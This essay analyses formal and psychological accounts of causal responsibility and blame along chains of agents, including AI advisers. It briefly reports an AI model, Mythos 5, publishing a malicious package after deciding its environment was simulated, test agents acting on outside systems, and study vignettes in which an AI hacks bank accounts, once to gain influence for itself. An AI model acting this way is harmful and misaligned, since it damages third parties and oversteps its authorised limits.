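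3. The event includes nothing superfluous. Throwing a rock can be a cause of a broken bottle, but throwing a rock and sneezing can't.

The second condition covers cases where no single event makes the difference. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, changing one vote doesn't affect the result. But if five of the other voters had supported her opponent, she would have won by only 6 to 5, and each of her six votes would have been decisive. Each of the 11 votes is therefore a cause of her victory.

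Chockler and Halpern turn this into a measure. If k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the event, then

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. In the 11-0 vote, k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6-5 vote, k is 0, so each of the six winning voters has degree 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second, so they aren't shares of a fixed total. They lie between 0 and 1, but *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they don't behave like probabilities.

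Halpern later modified the definition of a cause so that we may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Under this version, no single vote in the 11-0 vote is a cause, but any six votes together are. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) applies it to a car with an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. While the human driver is distracted, the detector senses an obstacle and signals to the assistant, which brakes. The car would have crashed if either the detector or the assistant had been off, so each caused the crash to be avoided, even though the detector doesn't operate the brakes.

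An adviser and an executor can form the same kind of chain. Suppose the executor acts only if the adviser tells him to, and the harm occurs only if he acts. Changing either person's action would prevent the harm, so each has degree of responsibility 1, and the measure doesn't distinguish the person who acted from the one who told him to.

The measure does distinguish the adviser from the executor if the adviser is redundant. Suppose two advisers independently recommend the same thing and either recommendation would have been enough. To make the outcome depend on one adviser, we have to silence the other, so each has degree 1/2. With ten such advisers, each has 1/10, while the executor still has 1. An agent is therefore less responsible by this measure when other advisers recommend the same thing, even if it says what it would have said alone.

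If someone else would have acted in the executor's place, the executor's degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies we allow. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If the model records which rock hit, Suzy has degree 1, because we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. But this requires imagining that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy, a perfect shot, misses. If we rule this out as unreasonable, Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. A soldier whose comrade would have fired in his place is in the same position as Suzy. The general who gave the order has degree 1 either way, provided that neither soldier would have fired without it.

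Chockler and Halpern account for what an agent knows with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the agent's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it considers possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

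An adviser and the person who carries out the advice can have different degrees of blame even when both have degree of responsibility 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacist recommends a dose he knows is fatal and thinks there is a 90% chance the nurse will give it. The nurse thinks there is a 1% chance it is fatal. She gives it and the patient dies. The pharmacist's degree of blame is 0.9 and the nurse's is 0.01. If the pharmacist had instead made an honest mistake and the nurse had noticed it but given the dose anyway, she would bear most of the blame.

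One can also calculate blame from what someone *should* have known. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Relative to what the doctor believed, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the side effect is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make his degree of blame quite high. The formula doesn't determine which state of knowledge a court should use.

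The same choice arises for Mythos 5, which published a malicious package after convincing itself that the internet it could see was simulated. It would bear little or no blame for harming real companies if judged by that belief, but much more if judged by what it should have concluded from the evidence. Anthropic described the model as reckless, which implies the second standard.

Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame has the strange consequence that persuaders are less to blame if they doubt they will be obeyed. A pharmacist who thought there was only a 20% chance that the nurse would obey would have a degree of blame of 0.2, even if he wanted the patient dead just as much. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the agent's alternatives, both of which seem necessary for moral judgments.

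Ramírez Abarca distinguishes informational responsibility, which requires an agent to have brought about an outcome knowingly, from motivational responsibility, which also requires the agent to have done so intentionally. Both require the agent to be the outcome's material author, so a pharmacist who carefully plans a murder but leaves the injection to a nurse may not qualify for either. He might still be responsible in a passive sense, for allowing an outcome he was to some extent able to prevent.

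### Whether the agent could have prevented the outcome

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a strategic definition of responsibility, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. To apply this to Jones and Smith, suppose Jones first decides whether to tell his lie. Smith hears what Jones says and then decides whether to shoot. As before, Clifford dies if Smith shoots and lives if he doesn't, whatever Jones says.

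Jones tells the lie and Smith shoots. We can work backwards from the last decision:

1. Smith could have held fire after hearing the lie, and Clifford would certainly have lived. Smith is therefore responsible for the death.
2. Jones could have kept quiet, but Smith would still have been able to shoot. Nothing Jones could have said would have guaranteed Clifford's survival, so he is not responsible.

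This holds even if Smith would not have shot Clifford without the lie. In a causal model where Smith shoots if and only if he hears the lie, Jones has degree of responsibility 1.

Kerkhove and colleagues prove a result that explains the disagreement. Roughly, a group's actions are a cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it, *provided that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes*. If we assume that Smith would have held fire without the lie, Jones had such a strategy, which was to keep quiet. Under the strategic definition we can't assume this, because Smith remains free to shoot anyway. The disagreement is therefore about whether to treat Smith as a mechanism or a free agent, rather than about what Jones did.

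Supplying the means is different from persuading. If Smith had no gun and could get one only from Jones, Jones could have saved Clifford by refusing to hand it over, whatever Smith wanted:

| What Jones does | Jones's degree of responsibility | Could Jones have guaranteed that Clifford lived? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a lie without which Smith would not have shot | 1 | No |
| Tells a lie, though Smith would have shot anyway | 0 | No |
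| Supplies the only gun Smith could get | 1 | Yes |

Kennedy is in a similar position to the supplier in the last row. If the man couldn't have got heroin elsewhere, Kennedy could have prevented his death by keeping the syringe. Kennedy would be responsible under a strategic definition, but the House of Lords held that he did not cause the death.

Jiang and Naumov base their definition on the principle that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. They attribute it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, although he stated it in 1969 in order to reject it. He imagined a man who does something for his own reasons, while someone else secretly stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. The man couldn't have done otherwise, but the other person never had to act, and most people would still hold the man responsible. A strategic definition has trouble with this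 case for the same reason it has trouble with replaceable soldiers.

Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, adds another kind of responsibility for games in which agents take turns. To be responsible for "seeing to" an outcome, an agent must be able to guarantee it from the start, keep that ability throughout, and make the move that rules out the last alternative. Smith meets these conditions, but Jones doesn't. A doctor who leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and cures him on the seventh doesn't meet them either, because the patient might have died in the meantime. Shi thinks such a doctor deserves no credit for seeing to the cure.

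Under a strategic definition, sometimes nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov discuss a prisoner on death row who will be spared only if both a clemency board and the state's governor support him. The board decides first and refuses, and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent. The board couldn't have guaranteed that he would live, because the governor might have refused too. The governor couldn't have saved him once the board had refused. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap.

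Shi's definition of seeing to an outcome does hold the board responsible for the execution. Shi also considers higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for facts about responsibility. If the board had supported the prisoner, either he would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for his death. The board could therefore have prevented a death for which nobody was responsible, so it is responsible for this responsibility gap. Shi proves that such gaps always disappear at a high enough order.

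The order in which agents act can also create or remove a gap. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles each choose a red, white or blue costume for a dance competition, and will be disqualified unless Ann matches at least one of the men. If they choose independently, none of them can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can guarantee one, so she alone is responsible if they fail. If Bob and then Charles choose after Ann, either of them could match her, so both are responsible if neither does, and each can blame the other.

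Finding such gaps in a large organisation may be impractical. Jiang and Naumov prove, under standard assumptions in computer science, that no efficient general method can tell from a compact description of a decision process whether it has a gap, even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order. The check is fast if we write out the whole tree of possible decisions, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

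### An adviser that nobody can punish

Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends a fatal dose, and a nurse gives it to a patient who would have lived if either the chatbot or the nurse had acted differently. Both then have degree of responsibility 1. The hospital also has degree 1 for installing the chatbot, as does the developer if the hospital would otherwise have had no chatbot. Under the strategic definition, only the nurse is responsible, because she could have refused to give the dose and nobody else could have stopped her from giving it.

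Neither result helps much in deciding whom to punish. We can't meaningfully fine or imprison a chatbot. We can punish the nurse, but if she had no reason to suspect the dose, her degree of blame is close to 0. The strategic definition leaves no gap because it depends only on whether she *could* have refused, not on whether she had any reason to.

This should make us cautious about giving a human the final decision in order to make someone accountable. Formally, it does make that person accountable, just as choosing her costume last makes Ann accountable. But Ann can see what the others are wearing, while a nurse who has a few seconds to approve each recommendation can't tell whether it is safe. The hospital may simply have arranged for her to take the blame.

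In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a different kind of responsibility gap. Their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to hold the makers responsible, but the machines can't be responsible either. This gap would exist even with only one machine and one maker.

However, a developer or hospital can be to blame without knowing which patient a chatbot will harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 of its recommendations is fatal and nurses catch 90% of those. Each recommendation then has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone, so a nurse deciding whether to give one dose has a degree of blame of about 0.0001 if she follows it. If the hospital expects to use 50,000 recommendations, and errors are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one patient will die. Because the hospital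 decided whether to use the chatbot at all, its degree of blame for the fact that the chatbot's errors kill someone is about 0.993.

This is a good argument for holding deployers answerable, and developers too if they know the error rate and sell to many hospitals. But it depends on what we count as the outcome. If nurses working alone would make even more fatal mistakes, someone would almost certainly have died of a wrong dose without the chatbot too. The hospital would then be much less to blame for the fact that someone died of a wrong dose. Introducing the chatbot might even have been the right decision, though it would still have caused the deaths of some patients who would otherwise have lived.

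We can also make someone answerable without showing that they are to blame. Employers often have to compensate people whom their employees injure, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This is a sensible rule for compensation, because owners and manufacturers can pay and are well placed to prevent the next accident. But Jiang and Naumov don't argue enough for the claim about moral responsibility. If Matthias is right that nobody could have foreseen a particular harm, making a company pay for it doesn't show that the company did wrong.

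In the incidents of 2026, the people running the tests had much more control than Matthias assumes. Both AISI and Anthropic could have prevented their agents' actions on outside systems by cutting off the internet, whatever the models chose to do. The testers therefore meet the strategic definition, even though they didn't intend the harm and may not have expected it. In addition, no one's free and informed choice came between Mythos 5's package and the security firm's scanner that ran it.

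The case for holding users responsible is strongest when they have information that the system and its developer lack. If a user tells a model that he is testing his own company's network when he is attacking someone else's, the model is much like the nurse with the mislabelled syringe. The user's free and informed act also comes after the developer releases the model, so under the reasoning in *Kennedy*, the developer would not have caused the attack.

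The law could still regulate the developer. Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, but supplying heroin was still a crime. Similarly, a law could penalise a company for releasing a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards, without requiring proof that the company caused what any particular user did with it.

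## How people assign cause and blame along a chain

English juries often have to decide whether one person caused a death to which someone else also contributed, and they rely partly on their ordinary idea of a cause. Psychologists study this idea by asking people to read a short story about a harmful outcome and rate, usually from 0 to 100, how much each character caused the outcome and how much blame each deserves.

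Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the agent's state of mind, but base blame and punishment on both that and the causal link to the harm. One odd result is that someone who tries to cause harm and fails gets less blame if the harm then happens for an unrelated reason than if it never happens. So if Smith ignores Jones's lie and a stranger kills Clifford that evening, people would probably blame Jones less than if Clifford had lived.

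### One person instructs another

Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, tested a case much like that of Jones and Smith. Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica. Ben does so, and she dies. Ben says he would not have attacked her without the instruction. Ninety participants in the UK gave Ben an average rating of 89.9 for causal responsibility and Adam 75.0. The average blame ratings were closer, at 91.0 for Ben and 83.4 for Adam.

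Ben's rating may be higher partly because he was closer to the death. In a second study, some participants read a version in which Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg, and later dies because the injury makes her fall downstairs. Both men got lower ratings for causal responsibility, and their ratings no longer differed detectably. The drop was only just statistically significant, and the average ratings stayed above 75, so participants seem to have still seen both men as causes of her death.

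The instigator's intention also matters. In a third study, when Adam wanted Veronica dead, his rating was 88.9 and Ben's was 91.8, with no detectable difference between them. When Adam only wanted Ben to rough her up, the ratings were 80.3 and 95.4. Ben's intention had no detectable effect, even though in one version Adam ordered a killing and Ben meant only to rough her up. The result for Adam fits an earlier finding in *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) that people rate intentional and foreseeable actions as more causal and more blameworthy.

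The participants did not separate killer from accomplice as sharply as English law does, and gave both men high ratings for causing the death.

### An AI carries out a request

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, replaced one of the two people with an AI system. In their first study, a user, Henry, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't suggest anything illegal, but the AI decides to hack hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Fifty participants rated the AI at 80.4 for causing the losses and Henry at 42.2. They also blamed the AI more (78.4 to 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 to 38.1).

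The AI was closer to the losses than Henry, broke the law, and chose the hacking, so any of these could explain its higher rating. In their own explanations, participants most often mentioned intention or foreseeability (26%), followed by autonomy (20%) and norm-breaking (18%).

The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Henry tells it to get the money by hacking the bank. In another, he asks only for money, as before. In the third, he merely mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI works out that money would increase its own influence.

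| What the AI decides | Henry's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Only the means | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| Both the goal and the means | 48.0 | 78.1 |

The reversal in order seems to depend on who chose to hack. Closeness to the outcome can't explain it, because the AI does the hacking in all three versions. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because an AI that seeks power for itself seems much more independent than one trying to please a user. Henry still got 48 in the third version, although he had only talked about his plans.

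When Ben obeyed Adam, participants rated Ben as more causal than Adam, but when the AI obeyed Henry, they rated Henry as more causal than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse, but see an obedient AI as under its user's control. This is plausible, but they didn't measure perceived control, and the murder and hacking cases may differ in other ways.

Separate evidence suggests that seeing an AI as an agent affects how much responsibility people give it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), participants gave an AI system more responsibility for an artwork when the researchers described it as an artist than when they called it an artist's tool.

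### An AI gives the instruction

The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI tells Henry to get money and he does the hacking. This is the closest of these experiments to the case of an AI that acts through a person. In one version the AI tells him to hack the bank. In the other it tells him only to "generate money quickly", and he chooses hacking himself. The table compares these versions with the matching ones from the second study:

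| Instruction | Who gives it and who hacks | Instructor's causal rating | Hacker's causal rating | Instructor's blame | Hacker's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Henry instructs, AI hacks | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Hack the bank | AI instructs, Henry hacks | 56.3 | 84.4 | 57.3 | 87.1 |
| Get money | Henry instructs, AI hacks | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Get money | AI instructs, Henry hacks | 27.4 | 92.7 | 25.9 | 93.9 |

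(These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different averages for the third study.)

When the instruction was to hack the bank, Henry got higher ratings than the AI, whether he gave the order or carried it out. The AI's causal ratings were also similar in both roles. When the instruction was only to get money, participants gave higher ratings to whoever chose to hack. But an AI that prompted Henry was rated much lower (27.4) than Henry was when he prompted an AI (50.9).

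The ratings reflect more than what people think would have happened otherwise. When the AI told Henry to hack the bank, participants thought the losses would have been about equally likely without the AI (30.8) as without Henry (29.3), but they rated Henry 28 points higher as a cause. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the two would score equally if both were necessary. When the AI asked only for money, participants thought the losses would have been more likely without the AI (46.3) than without Henry (22.6), so part of the AI's low rating may come from a belief that Henry might have hacked the bank anyway.

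Comparisons between the second and third studies are less secure than those within each study, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the third study's participants were about seven years older on average.

People sometimes hold machines more responsible than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 participants read about driving mistakes that led to crashes. They blamed automated drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes, and thought the automated drivers had done more to cause the crashes. People also hold an AI responsible when it only helps a human driver, according to *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023). They may judge a driving error differently from a decision to commit a crime.

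The third study also leaves out most of what is worrying about acting through other people. The AI simply tells Henry what to do, without lying to him, flattering him or pressuring him. Earlier research has found that people assign less responsibility to someone who was manipulated by another person. If the AI had convinced Henry that the bank had hired him to test its security, he would probably have received lower ratings and the AI higher ones. The rating of 27.4 is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge an AI that used deception.

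### Developers and components

In the fourth study, the AI does the hacking again, but the story adds a developer who is at fault. When Henry asks for hacking, the developer has found in testing that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, but releases it anyway to beat competitors. When Henry asks only for money, the developer has failed to do adequate security tests, and Henry leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes shopping. The causal ratings were:

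| What Henry asks for | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Only money | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

The developer got a high rating in both versions, despite taking no part in the hacking. When Henry asked only for money, the developer also got more blame than the AI (82.2 to 68.5). Henry's causal rating was about 13 points lower than in the matching version of the second study, which had no developer, while the AI's rating did not change detectably. Henry's rating fell even though he behaved worse this time by leaving the AI unsupervised, so the developer's presence seems to have made him look better by comparison.

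Carro and Lagnado say these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. But that idea concerns whether it is *fair* to hold a developer responsible, and a survey can only show whether people are willing to. The developer in these stories had also ignored warnings or skipped tests. To learn what people think about a real gap, the researchers would need a story in which the developer did everything right.

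The fifth study divides the AI into a language model, which plans the hacking and writes instructions, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When Henry asked only for money, the tool's rating for causing the losses was 78.4, the model's was 68.7 and Henry's was 25.0. When he asked for hacking, his rating was 88.7, and the ratings for the model (51.8) and the tool (56.7) didn't differ detectably.

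The language model in this story only gives instructions, like the delivery planner that got no credit as an intermediary in Triantafyllou and colleagues' experiment. Participants gave the model nearly as much causal responsibility as they gave the tool that broke into the accounts.

Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7. This overstates the change, because 68.7 is the language model's rating alone and the average for the two components is about 73.5. Henry's rating fell much further, from 50.9 to 25.0, although he did nothing different. Participants rated each character on a separate scale, so they didn't have to take points from Henry to rate the second component. They may still have felt that less responsibility was left for him.

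### Whether the outcome depended on luck

The responsibility people assign to someone at the start of a chain may also depend on how easily the chain could have failed. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) calls a causal link robust if the action would still have led to the outcome under many background circumstances. In one of its examples, a lit match sets fire to a cask of rum on a ship. The ship burns, the insurers lose a lot of money, and a ruined executive kills himself. The link between the match and the suicide is not robust, because a small change at any stage would have prevented the death.

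Robust actions are usually more likely to succeed, so the researchers had to separate robustness from the chance of success. In one experiment, job applicants take an exam on either algorithms or cryptography. Applicants who spend three days studying both subjects have a 50% chance of passing whichever exam they get. Those who spend three days on cryptography alone have a 70% chance if the exam is on cryptography and a 30% chance if it is on algorithms, which averages 50% if the two subjects are equally likely.

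For the case where cryptography comes up and both kinds of applicant pass, twenty students rated how responsible the applicants were for passing. Those who had studied both subjects averaged 69.8, compared with 52.8 for those who had studied only cryptography. (These averages include applicants who studied for five days.) The specialists had the better chance of passing once cryptography came up, but the students seem to have seen them as lucky.

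The result depends on whether people are asked about responsibility or causation. In a follow-up with 60 students, half rated how responsible the applicants were, and those who had studied both subjects again scored higher. The other half rated how much studying had caused the result, and the specialists scored higher, by 76.4 to 63.6. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that we judge responsibility from the position of the person deciding what to do, but judge the strength of a cause from what actually happened.

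A persuader's success can also depend on luck. These results suggest that people would hold Jones less responsible if his lie worked only because Smith happened to be drunk and carrying a gun than if it would have worked on any day.

Now suppose that if Smith had refused, Jones would have tried a second man, then a third, and finally shot Clifford himself. By the usual test, Jones's lie to Smith made no difference, because Clifford would have died without it, but that seems like a poor reason to excuse Jones. His plan was robust even if the lie was not, because the plan would have worked whatever Smith chose. Robustness therefore helps explain why we might attribute an outcome more strongly to an agent that would have found another way to bring it about, even though each step the agent took made less difference.

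This is also a reason to ask how an AI system responds to obstacles. If the agent running Mythos 5 had got its malicious code accepted by persisting after the student's warning, the outcome would have looked more like the agent's doing and less like luck with one careless maintainer.

However, Grinfeld and colleagues varied how much a single action depended on its circumstances and didn't test back-up plans. They also used games, free kicks in football and exams, not crimes. Extending their result to a persistent persuader is reasonable, but none of these studies tested that case.

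### Whether the law should follow these judgments

Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If jurors use their intuitions anyway, they may find it hard to apply a rule that conflicts with those intuitions. The participants also paid attention to who intended the harm, who could foresee it and who chose the means, all of which criminal law has good reasons to care about.

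But people's judgments also depend on things that should not affect whether someone caused an outcome. The Psychologist describes a 1992 finding by Mark Alicke that people were more likely to blame a speeding driver for causing an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. His motive may reflect his character, but it doesn't change how the accident happened.

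A company might also be able to exploit these intuitions. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed the system more and the company less. This was only a correlation, but together with the study of AI art, it suggests that if liability followed public intuition, a developer could reduce its share by presenting its product as an independent agent, without making it any safer.

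Even a reliable judgment about causation doesn't settle who should be liable. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) discuss a case in which police marksmen shot a barrister. They were found causally but not legally responsible for his death, because they had acted in reasonable self-defence or defence of others.

The surveys are more useful for predicting what jurors will do, but they have limits here too. All five of Carro and Lagnado's studies use the same hacking story and online participants from the UK and the US. The story states exactly what each character did, which is often the main dispute in court. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), which also relies on a fictional case, warns that its results can't be applied directly to legal professionals.

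Participants readily assign an AI system 70 or 80 out of 100 points of blame, but an AI system can't pay compensation, so a court may tell jurors to divide the fault among the people and companies involved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies how mock jurors reassign fault when they can no longer assign any to the AI, and calls the shift "blame leakage". The paper compares this with what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator gets too much of the responsibility. In a hospital, that operator could be a nurse who followed a chatbot's advice.
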